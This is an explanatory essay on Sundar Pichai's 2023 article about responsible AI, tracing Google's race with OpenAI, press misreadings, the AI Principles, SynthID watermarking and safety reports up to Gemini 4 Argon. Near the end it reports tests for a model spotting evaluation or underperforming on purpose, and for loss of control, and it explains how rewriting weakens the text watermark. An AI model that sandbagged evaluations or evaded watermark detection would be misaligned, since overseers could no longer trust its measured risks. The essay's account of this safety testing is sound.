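# Sundar Pichai's 2023 article "Building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters"

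## What Pichai wrote, and how the headline and the press changed it

"Building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters" is the headline of an opinion article by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The Financial Times published it in May 2023, when several technology companies were rushing to release new AI products. In the article, Pichai objects to the idea that this was merely a contest between companies. He describes how Google is trying to build AI responsibly and asks the United States and Europe to work together on rules for AI.

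Pichai joined Google in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015. Google had used AI in its products for years, but the excitement of 2023 was about generative AI, which Bloomberg's *Big Tech Companies Want AI Regulation* (2023) defined as machine-learning software that can create new images, video, text and code. OpenAI, an American start-up backed by Microsoft, released its generative AI chatbot, ChatGPT, in late November 2022. By early February it had more than 100 million users. Google's own scientists had made many of the breakthroughs that led to ChatGPT, as TIME pointed out in a later profile of Pichai, but OpenAI's product started the boom and Google had to catch up.

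Microsoft soon put ChatGPT's technology into its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of people who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, pairs this remark with the "code red" that a Google manager declared. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard (renamed Gemini in 2024), on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March. At its developer conference in May, Google dropped the waiting list for Bard and showed a version of its search engine that writes answers above the usual links. Pichai's article came out later that month.

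### The article in order

Pichai calls AI "the most profound technology humanity is working on today". The line was familiar, as Fortune (2023) had noted a month earlier that he had been comparing AI with fire and electricity for five years. He writes that some people "have tried to reduce this moment to just a competitive AI race", while Google sees "so much more than that". He says Google has been bringing AI to its users for over a decade and cares deeply about doing so, but "what matters even more is the race to build AI responsibly" and to make sure that society as a whole gets it right.

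Pichai gives three ways Google is going about this, and the first is "boldly pursuing innovations". Here he mostly lists useful products, which help drivers find routes that burn less fuel, help Ukrainian refugees communicate in their new homes, and forecast floods further ahead. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, gave scientists a new understanding of more than 200 million proteins. Pichai adds that Google lets other companies build on its AI through its cloud services and is starting a fund to help social enterprises use AI.

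This is a slightly odd way to begin an account of responsibility, because none of it is about being careful. Pichai counts building helpful AI, and getting it to people, as part of building AI responsibly. That is defensible, since a flood warning that nobody receives does no good, but it means that his responsible race overlaps a great deal with the commercial one, and a company could compete quite hard in both at once.

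The second way is to develop and deploy the technology responsibly, and here Pichai introduces caution. He cites the AI Principles, the rules for its own work that Google published in 2018, and an experimental video-dubbing tool that Google offered only to authorised partners because it feared misuse. He also mentions a promise, made that same month, to provide ways of identifying content that Google's services had generated with AI.

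The third way is working with others, including lawmakers. City AM's *Google boss Sundar Pichai warns AI is 'too important not to regulate'* quoted most of this part. Pichai thinks good policy will take "deep discussions between governments, industry experts, publishers, academia and civil society". He repeats his belief that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". He adds that legislators "may not need to start from scratch", since existing regulations provide useful frameworks. He says the United States and Europe, as allies, should work together to create "robust, pro-innovation frameworks". He ends with the benefits, calling AI a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to reach climate goals and keep economies competitive, and admits that much work remains.

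Pichai's examples suggest that he was writing for European readers. The drivers are in Europe, AlphaFold is presented as a collaboration with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the start-up programme supports European entrepreneurs, and the new fund is for "Europe's most pressing challenges". The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, the first broad law on AI by a Western government, and Pichai met EU regulators at the end of that month, so the article seems partly addressed to the people writing the law.

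### "Only" and "even more"

The sentence in the headline does not appear in the article, though people usually quote it as Pichai's own. The closest line is the one about what matters "even more", which commits him to a different claim.

Pichai writes that Google cares deeply about bringing AI to its users, and that building it responsibly matters "even more". The headline's "only" implies that the race to get products to market does not matter at all. Pichai did not write that, and it would have been a strange thing for the head of a public company to write in the spring of 2023. His complaint about race talk is also milder than it first looks, because he objects to people who see "just" a competitive race, which leaves room for there being one.

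The difference between the headline and the sentence in the article matters to anyone who wants to hold Pichai to his words. Evidence that Google cared about beating Microsoft and OpenAI would be enough to refute the headline, and nearly any product launch that year would help. Pichai promises less in the article, and that promise is harder to refute. Someone would need to find cases where speed and care conflicted and check which one Google chose.

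An editor at the Financial Times most likely changed "even more" to "only" in the headline, though Google's press office may have suggested or approved the wording. Newspapers usually write their own headlines, including for outside contributors, and neither Google nor the Financial Times seems to have commented on this one. The full headline, "Google CEO: building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters", was reproduced in Slashdot's *Google CEO* thread and by the technology blogger Stephen E Arnold in ArnoldIT's *More Google PR* (2023). Its opening is a small clue that an editor wrote it, because editors use that form to attribute a statement to somebody else, and people do not normally introduce their own articles with their job title.

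### How the press reported it

Reports disagree on the day the article appeared. Prarthana Prakash's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments to regulate* (2023), in Fortune, gives Monday, 22 May. Business Insider's *Google's CEO Sundar Pichai says AI is 'too important not to regulate well'* (2023) gives Tuesday, 23 May, as does Moon's *How three tech insiders view AI regulation* (2023), which the news site Semafor published at 6:59 that morning, New York time. Perhaps the article went online overnight, when it was already Tuesday in London but still Monday in New York. Or Prakash may have given it the date of an OpenAI blog post she also discussed, which came out on the Monday. The 23rd has better support, but the 22nd can't be ruled out.

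That blog post shaped the coverage of Pichai's article. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues called for an international authority over the most powerful AI, modeled on the agency that oversees nuclear power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. Several outlets covered Pichai and Altman in the same story, and Fortune's headline described both as "begging governments to regulate".

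"Begging" does not fit what Pichai wrote. He agreed that governments should regulate AI, then focused on how they should do it, calling for regulation that was balanced, favourable to innovation and built on existing rules where possible. He proposed nothing like Altman's inspectors. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Agrees With Sam Altman, Elon Musk* went further by adding Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause and was now talking about an independent oversight committee. Its only evidence of agreement is that the three men wanted rules and wanted various groups to help write them. Moon distinguished Pichai's position from Altman's. She also compared the two men with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who wanted the industry to regulate itself, and they do look rather similar next to him.

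Business Insider made a more serious mistake. It reported that Pichai "noted that some companies are locked in a race to become first movers", with the result that safety "is being overlooked". The "some" in Pichai's sentence are people who describe the moment as a race, so he is complaining about commentators. He does not accuse any company of rushing or anyone of neglecting safety. The misreading turns a fairly bland remark into an attack on his rivals, which would have been awkward given how quickly Google itself was releasing products.

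Business Insider also reported Pichai as saying that AI is "becoming" too important not to regulate well as it develops. He wrote that he "still" believed AI was that important. He had already called for regulation in January 2020, in the newspaper that ran his 2023 article, as Axios' *Google CEO calls for balanced regulations on artificial intelligence* (2020) reported.

A version of the first-mover claim turns up again in Walia, in *CEO Sundar Pichai says Google cares deeply about responsible AI*, an article for the Microsoft news site OnMSFT. She softened it to a "risk" that some companies put being first ahead of safety. Her article has many of the same details as Business Insider's, in much the same order, so this is probably one misreading that travelled and not two reporters independently finding the same meaning in the text. (Walia also has European drivers finding fuel-efficient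 routes with the help of Gmail.)

City AM, by contrast, quoted the "even more" sentence correctly. The payments news site PYMNTS quoted the same sentence when it returned to the article in June, and did not repeat the headline.

### First reactions

The first readers to reply were hostile. On Slashdot, a long-running forum for programmers, one called the article "a sales pitch" with a good deal of self-congratulation. Another translated it as "We're behind the game and losing in the AI race". A third suspected that Google, being behind, was trying to make its competitors look evil. These are mostly pseudonymous comments on an excerpt, posted under the headline with "only" in it, and they are weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

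One commenter wrote that Google was keeping Bard out of the European Union because the chatbot did not respect privacy law, an awkward point for an article with so many European examples. Another brought up the AI ethics researchers whom Google had dismissed. Commenters also disagreed about the word "responsible". One suggested that a chief executive answers to shareholders, so from Pichai's position a profitable AI is a responsible one. Others replied that nobody can be responsible without being ethical.

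The clearest direct reply to the article from a named critic was Arnold's, on 23 May. He mocked three passages from the article. He wrote that Google was trying "to catch faster race cars with words", and that a company that kept paying fines to regulators was a poor teacher of principles. His last objection is the most interesting because it does not depend on Google's motives. He argued that nobody can honestly promise to act responsibly with AI, because it is full of unknowns and people are bad at predicting the future.

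This goes too far. People often have to act responsibly without being able to foresee the results, and they have ordinary ways of doing so, such as testing a product before release or releasing it to a few people first. But Arnold is right that the promise means little until somebody says which of these steps the company will take.

The Daily Beast's *Google Wants to Play Both Sides of the AI Arms Race* had argued earlier in May, after the developer conference, that Google's talk of responsibility was covering for its conduct. It reported that Pichai and his colleagues kept stressing responsibility on stage while they opened a more powerful Bard to anyone in more than 180 countries. It gave Google some credit for planning to mark AI-generated images, but found that the technical report on Bard's new underlying model was vague about the training data, which Google's earlier reports had usually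 been open about.

Policy people mostly responded to technology executives' calls for regulation in general rather than to Pichai's article. Numerous officials working on the AI Act told Bloomberg that calling for oversight in America earned the companies good publicity while they steered European law toward friendlier rules. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, thought that early regulation could let the leading companies "consolidate their lead". Alexandre Lebrun, who runs a medical AI start-up in Paris and used to work at Meta, was more charitable. He told Quartz that regulators have been targeting the big companies for years, and that asking for rules is "like being a good student, showing some goodwill".

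Most of these critics argued that Google praised responsibility because it was behind or wanted friendlier laws. They may well have been right, but a selfish motive doesn't make what Pichai wrote false. On 12 June he gave Bloomberg his own explanation for Google's late start. "We've been cautious," he said, and there were areas "where we've chosen not to be the first to put a product out". It is hard to tell from outside whether a company is careful or just slow, at least until a rival forces it to hurry. The interviewer also asked about Nadella's boast that Microsoft had made Google "dance", and Pichai replied that he thought Nadella had said it so that the interviewer would ask him about it.

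## Whether Google was in a competitive race

Pichai objected to people who saw "just a competitive AI race" and then described a race of his own, so he was using the word in more than one sense. It could refer to at least three kinds of competition. One is a race to market, in which companies try to release AI products before their rivals do. Another is a race to build the most capable model, which happens mostly inside laboratories and which a company can lead with nothing on sale. A third is competition on safety, in which a company gains by being more careful than its rivals, as a carmaker can by doing well in crash tests.

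A company can be slower to market than its rivals without having worse technology. At the end of 2022 Google was losing the race to market, but it already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT, according to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald also carried. Google had offered LaMDA to only a small number of people.

In the article, Pichai plays down the race to market and mentions neither Microsoft nor OpenAI. The "race to build AI responsibly" that he endorses is a shared goal rather than a competition on safety. He names nobody to beat and wants "society" to get it right, and Google would lose nothing if OpenAI became more careful. Calling this goal a race mostly makes it sound more urgent.

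Pichai is optimistic about the race to build better models, at least if many people join in. Given the high stakes, he writes, "the more people there are working to advance the science of AI, the better". The people who had called for a pause two months earlier saw the same stakes and concluded nearly the opposite, because each additional laboratory is another competitor that might not wait. Pichai specifies that he means better for "expanding opportunities", so perhaps he was considering only the benefits. If so, his sentence doesn't address the risks that concerned his critics.

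### The "code red"

The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, upending existing plans. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, returned for meetings about AI strategy. The newspaper had seen a slide presentation outlining Google's plans to unveil more than 20 new products that year. For a chatbot version of its search engine, Google's priorities included accuracy and safety. For other products the standard was lower, and Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output but did not expect to prevent it.

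The slides also described a fast track for reviews, the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve products more quickly. According to the slides, Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He then competed on safety, at least in words, by promising that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful.

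Pichai answered some of this at the end of March in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an interview for a New York Times podcast. He said the faster reviews were about removing big-company bottlenecks, and that Google's commitment to safety was "unwavering". This is a fair answer about the Green Lane, because a review that spends less time in a queue can be just as careful. It doesn't explain the recalibration, because a company can clear bottlenecks without changing how much risk it accepts.

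Pichai did not accept the term "code red", but said he was "definitely asking teams to move with urgency". He laughed as he said, "I did not issue a code red," and allowed that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* presented his October 2025 remarks about the period as confirming the pressure known as a code red, but the phrase is not in the words it quoted from him.

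Pichai also told Hard Fork that it sometimes concerned him when people used the word "race". Earlier in the interview, he had compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" that Google had put in a race with more powerful cars.

### The dispute over Bard's launch

In April 2023, Bloomberg used internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers to investigate what Google did when someone inside the company said a product was not ready. Insurance Journal also ran the investigation, as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

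Google had asked employees to try Bard before its public release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

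In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles, told its members that some compromises might be necessary. Google scores its products on several measures before release. Engineers still had to reach 100 percent on child safety, but she suggested that a product might not need 99 percent on fairness, her term for reducing bias, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. In March 2023 members of her team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard could cause harm and should not be released yet. Gennai overruled them, according to Bloomberg's sources. Google opened Bard to the public as an "experiment" shortly afterwards.

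Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. That group chose "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google's spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in the teams working on it. Some employees told Bloomberg the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

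In reply, Gennai gave a different account of who made the decision and mentioned some precautions, but did not dispute that Google launched Bard against its reviewers' advice. The employees who thought Bard safer than its rivals may also have been right, since Bard could be safer than ChatGPT and still fall short of what Google's reviewers wanted. Google also held back some capability out of caution. Pichai told Hard Fork that Bard ran on one of the company's smaller models because he did not want to release a more capable one before Google could handle it. Bard got lukewarm reviews partly for that reason.

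Together, this evidence is enough to say that Google was in a race to market in early 2023 and that the race changed its decisions.

### Why a company in a race might want rules

Pichai's call for regulation could still be sincere. In a hypothetical example, two firms have similar chatbots, and each can test for longer or release now. The invented numbers below show how well each firm does, with firm A's result first.

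| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A releases now** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 2 by testing and 4 by releasing. So A should release no matter what B does, and B should reason the same way. Both then release and get 4 each, although both would have preferred to test and get 6 each.

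Now suppose a law takes 3 points from any firm that releases early. If the other firm tests, a firm gets 5 by releasing early and 6 by testing. If the other firm releases early, it gets 1 by releasing early and 2 by testing. Both firms therefore test and get 6, and neither loses points under the law. So a firm could release as fast as it can today and sincerely want a law against early release.

But the law has to cover both firms. If only A faces the penalty, A will test while B releases, and A will get 2, less than the 4 it got with no law.

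Pichai reasoned similarly about the proposed pause. When Hard Fork asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop for six months, he answered "but if others aren't doing that", and said that no pause would be effective without governments. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the letter proposing the pause had already called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. Pichai supported regulation but not a moratorium. He may have had other objections to a moratorium, but he was rejecting one solution to the problem he had just described.

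### When being careful pays

The penalty need not come from a government. If customers deserted any firm that released too early, the firms would have the same reason to test, and they would be competing on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out when this happens. (All three were then at OpenAI, whose chatbot later set off Google's hurry.)

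Companies benefit from being careful when buyers prefer safer products and can identify them, and when causing harm can damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits or fines. Drug companies are also eager to reach the market first, but these pressures have raised the lowest safety standards in their industry to a level that most people accept. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker for AI companies, because buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complicated model and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

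Anyone could compare Bard's answers with ChatGPT's in a few minutes, but the public could not see Bard's fairness score or risk evaluation. Google suffered for using a weaker model and got little visible credit for the caution behind that choice.

Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies hold back together. Four correspond to numbers in the table: a large gain from both testing (the 6s), little extra gain from releasing alone (the 8), a small loss from testing alone (the 2), and a bad outcome for everyone if both release (the 4s). The fifth is trust, which makes no difference in the example because a firm does better by releasing even if its rival is certain to test. But if the 8 were a 5, each firm would test whenever it expected the other to, and trust would matter a great deal.

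They also admit that the problem depends on going first being an advantage, which it may not be. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Pichai made a similar argument in 2024, when he told TIME that Google was not the first to build a search engine, a browser, maps or email. If he is right, Google could have waited longer to release Bard without putting itself at a serious disadvantage.

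### Whether the argument was too convenient

A company that is behind has an obvious reason to say that a different race matters more, and several of the article's first critics accused Google of doing this. The best reply is that Google had held back LaMDA before ChatGPT existed, when it had no need to make excuses for being behind. Employees told Bloomberg that Google had been cautious partly for ethical reasons. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, and City AM reported that he thought Google had faced more "reputational risk" than OpenAI.

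Google had other reasons to wait. It makes much of its money from search advertising, and the hosts of Hard Fork pointed out that a good chatbot might damage that business. When they asked Pichai how much of Bard's absence in 2022 was about safety and how much was about the product, he answered, "It's tough to say."

Google was cautious before it needed an excuse, so Pichai did not invent that caution for the Financial Times. But being cautious had put Google at little disadvantage while no rival had a popular chatbot. Within weeks of a rival having one, Google was planning to accept more risk.

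### From Bard to Gemini 4

Google was also competing to build the most capable model. Shortly before the article appeared, Pichai merged the company's two main AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, a decision he discussed in Decoder's *Google's Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023). Merging research groups does not by itself get a product out sooner, so the decision is best explained as an attempt to build better models.

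Pichai's public statements about competition have varied. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai* (Pastis, 2023) quotes him describing "a competitive moment" three weeks after the article. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won't be just one winner* (Lake, 2025) reported his prediction in May 2025 that all the big AI companies would do well. That would give Google less need to race, but it was planning to spend $75 billion that year, mostly on servers, data centres and networking, when analysts had expected $58 billion.

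Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had been more pessimistic that February. He told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe, and he wanted international rules because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". In April 2026 Pichai said that "America must take the lead" and develop AI "boldly and responsibly", as quoted in Business Today's *Sundar Pichai's AI warning* (2026). This call for American leadership is close to the competition between countries that Hassabis had warned about. Pichai kept the word "responsibly" from his 2023 article, but that article had described the United States and Europe as partners and had not asked either to lead.

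That same month Brin told hundreds of employees that Google DeepMind had to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Gemini had briefly overtaken its competitors in November 2025, but new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had put Google back in "catch-up mode". Opinion about who was ahead changed quickly. In May the notes to Hard Fork's *Our Field Trip to Google I/O* recommended an article called "How Google Is Starting to Win the A.I. Race", and by July investors were asking whether Google had fallen behind.

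Pichai answered doubters on an earnings call. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, quotes him as saying "we've had clearly frontier models" and admitting that Google needed to improve at coding. "Not losing" is the headline's phrase, so once again a headline was blunter about a race than Pichai's quoted words. But he no longer objected to the comparison. According to IT之家's *皮查伊驳斥谷歌AI落后论调* (2026), a Chinese account of the call, he said that Google was training a larger model to get back to the front and would release new versions of Gemini 4 almost monthly.

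In August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, connected the change with delays and departures: Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, one of Gemini's leaders had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Pichai gave a different reason in his memo to staff, which Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'* reproduced. He wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could concentrate on the future of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. Both accounts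 could be true, so the change is not clear evidence that Hassabis, who had warned about racing, lost to people who wanted to go faster.

Google unveiled Gemini 4 on 30 September. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) described it as a possible "massive catch-up" after a long gap in which Google released smaller, cheaper models while OpenAI and Anthropic "sprinted forward". Google said the new model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Bloomberg reported that some employees found it lacking, which Google denied. Google initially gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners while it did more testing. Mills suggested that people might judge the delay less harshly because OpenAI had just scrapped a model over safety problems. She also recalled an earlier Axios report that poor morale at Google DeepMind had contributed to Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay. If so,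 that delay was not entirely due to caution.

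## What "responsibly" meant, and how Google's record compares

Holding Gemini 4 back for more testing was responsible in an ordinary sense. Pichai used the word more broadly in 2023, and Google has since stretched its meaning further.

By "responsibly", Pichai partly meant in a way that benefits users, and a company fails at this when it leaves people out. He still used the word this way at a later AI summit in India, where he linked being responsible with stopping the digital divide from becoming an "AI divide", according to The Statesman's *'Best outcomes of AI are not guaranteed'*. He also mentioned the $15 billion Google was investing in Indian infrastructure.

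He also meant releasing products carefully, which includes testing them, restricting who can use them and making them harder to misuse. His main example is the video-dubbing tool.

Pichai left out the prevention of severe harm from the most capable models. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might act against its developers' wishes and they might be unable to stop it, which researchers call loss of control. He mentions "bad actors" and "potential harms", but the only misuse he describes is of a dubbing tool. People at Google were already thinking about much more severe harms. A week after the article, Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By April 2025, Google was also using "responsible" to cover preventing such harms, when *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah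 and colleagues, 2025) discussed preparing for artificial general intelligence.

A free and powerful chatbot could benefit people greatly and still be irresponsible in every other sense of the word. Because "responsibly" has all these meanings, a company can nearly always find one that fits what it has just done. Pichai's examples are easier to check because they describe things Google either kept doing or stopped doing.

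### The AI Principles

Pichai announced Google's AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google set out seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Pichai said Google would still help armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

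When Pichai wrote in 2023 that the principles were about "avoiding harmful applications", he was most likely thinking of this list. Google removed it on 4 February 2025. The new principles have three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) that closely resemble the three ways in his article. Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and said it would go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks.

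Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the reasons in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security, among other things. So Google used a race to justify relaxing a rule that Pichai had cited as evidence that the company cared about more than the race.

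The argument has some force, because if democratic governments need AI to defend themselves, a careful company that refuses to help may leave the work to a careless one. Human Rights Watch replied that Google was abandoning red lines it had set for itself, and that this showed why voluntary principles cannot replace law. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

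Even if Google's reasons were good, the change made it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account. Under the 2018 list, an outsider who found Google building a weapon could have said that it had broken its word. Now the outsider has to show that Google misjudged the benefits and risks, and Google makes that judgment itself. Some of its later military work would probably have passed the old test anyway, such as the Gemini access that the Pentagon gave its staff in December 2025, largely for office tasks.

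In *Our approach to the Gemini app*, Google still promises to build tools that align with its "public AI principles". Google can rewrite those principles whenever it likes, which would also change what it has promised.

### Universal Translator

Manyika showed Universal Translator at the developer conference in May 2023. It translated a recorded lecture, spoke the translation in a voice like the lecturer's and changed the lecturer's lip movements to match. Manyika warned that people could use the same technology to make deepfakes, convincing fake recordings of real people.

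Google seems never to have released a product under that name, but it has released most of what the tool did. In December 2024, YouTube began offering automatic dubbing to hundreds of thousands of channels, and in September 2025 it announced lip matching for dubbed videos. Dubbing is a fairly safe use of the technology because channel owners are translating their own videos and have little reason to fake what they said.

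Google took a bigger step in May 2025 when it released Veo 3, which generates realistic video with lip-synced speech from a written description. It was available first to subscribers in the United States and within days to people in dozens of other countries. Google blocked some harmful requests and put an invisible watermark in every video, but TIME's reporters were still able to use Veo 3 to make believable footage of riots and election fraud. After they contacted Google, the company said it would add a visible watermark too.

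In 2023 Google took a real precaution by letting only partners use the tool. By 2025 other companies were selling video generators, and Google was letting nearly anyone pay for a tool of this kind, relying on filters and watermarks instead. That may be reasonable, because with rival products available, keeping Veo from the public would have prevented fewer fakes than it would have two years earlier. But every company in the market can make the same argument about its rivals.

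### Marking what AI has made

Google has done best on the promise to identify content its AI generates. In August 2023 Google DeepMind introduced SynthID, an invisible watermark, for images made by some of Google's cloud customers, and later extended it to audio, text and video. By November 2025 Google had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content, and anyone could upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it.

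SynthID watermarks pictures by changing their pixels in ways that software can detect but people can't see. Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels to change. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained their method for text in *Nature* in 2024. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word from a list of likely ones. SynthID draws several candidates, uses a secret key to give each a score that looks random, and picks one through a tournament that favours high scores.

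In a simplified version, the system picks the higher-scoring of two candidate words, each with an even chance of scoring 1 or 0. If the candidates are different words, the chosen word scores 1 three times out of four. A text of 200 words would then have about 150 ones, compared with about 100 in ordinary writing. Someone with the key can count the ones, which readers don't notice. Dathathri and colleagues tested the real system on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

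The method can fail if someone rewrites half of the words, because the expected count drops from 150 to 125, which is harder to tell from chance. It also fails when the model is almost certain of the next word, as when naming the capital of France, because both candidates are the same word and the tournament changes nothing. Google has also warned that extreme editing can defeat the watermark in pictures.

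SynthID mostly identifies the output of Google's own models and those of a few partners, so a picture without the mark could still come from another company's AI. Pichai promised only to identify what Google generated "in our services", and Google has kept that promise. But it was slow with text, announcing watermarks for the answers of Bard's successor more than a year after Bard launched.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul promise

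None of Pichai's examples is about severe harm, so the safety reports for Google's most capable models are better evidence of how it handles that risk. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and soon made it free to use. It published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Between those dates, Dragan and colleagues published their post on the responsible path, which promised "proactive risk assessment". Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called the model's documentation "meager" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom on safety.

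Google explained in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. It published the report in June. By then it had found that the model had set off an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks, though it had not reached any of Google's danger thresholds.

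In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Hassabis, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and 15 other companies had voluntarily committed there to assess severe risks from their most advanced models, to be open with the public about how they did it, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played. Google answered that it was meeting the commitment and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute.

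The companies set no deadline in Seoul for publishing and made an exception for sensitive commercial information, so Google can argue that it kept to the wording. Its use of "experimental" is harder to defend. The label was a warning to expect mistakes, but it did not make the model any less capable of helping an attacker. Google may well have tested the model thoroughly before March, as it said, but for three weeks the public had to take its word for that, which a promise of openness is meant to make unnecessary.

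Google was quicker the next time. It released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month.

### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Argon, the first version of Gemini 4, as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google gave it first to cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind Program, which serves organisations that defend computer systems. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that these partners got the model without its usual guardrails. This apparently reckless choice has a sensible purpose, because people repairing a security flaw often need to know exactly how an attack on it would work. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. Google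 also took part in a voluntary American process for checking models before release.

Google again gave trusted partners access first, as it had with the Universal Translator, but this time the restricted period for Gemini 4 Argon lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that the model was available to everyone. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google also published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that month.

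This report has more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Google organised its tests around Critical Capability Levels, which its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines as levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk without further protections. If a model reaches one, Google must add protections but may still release it. Google first published the framework in May 2024, a year after Pichai's article.

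For Argon, Google assessed whether the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks, or with manipulating people. Independent testers also examined it for each of these dangers. Google tested how well its safeguards withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In the weapons tests, Google also looked for signs that Argon recognized it was being tested or was deliberately doing badly, since either could make the model appear less dangerous than it was.

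Google wrote about 30 pages on loss of control, which Pichai's article doesn't discuss. It also considered whether Argon could speed up AI research, since a model that helps build its successors could make AI advance faster than people can check it. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", but reported that AI was automating parts of the work while people remained involved.

On severe harm, Google is doing far more than Pichai described in 2023, and it publishes that work sooner than it did in early 2025. The main weakness is that Google chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. It has also left itself little time between models. Argon's successor arrived on 28 October, just over two weeks after Argon's wider release (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*).

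### What outsiders measured

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, the panel gave Google DeepMind a C, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which each got a C+. Google had received a D+ a year earlier and a C− in July. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people.

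The experts rely mainly on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records which dangers each company tested for and how fully it described its methods. A company that tests well but publishes little will therefore get a worse grade than its testing deserves. This is partly fair, because Google and others promised to publish, but the grades measure openness at least as much as safety.

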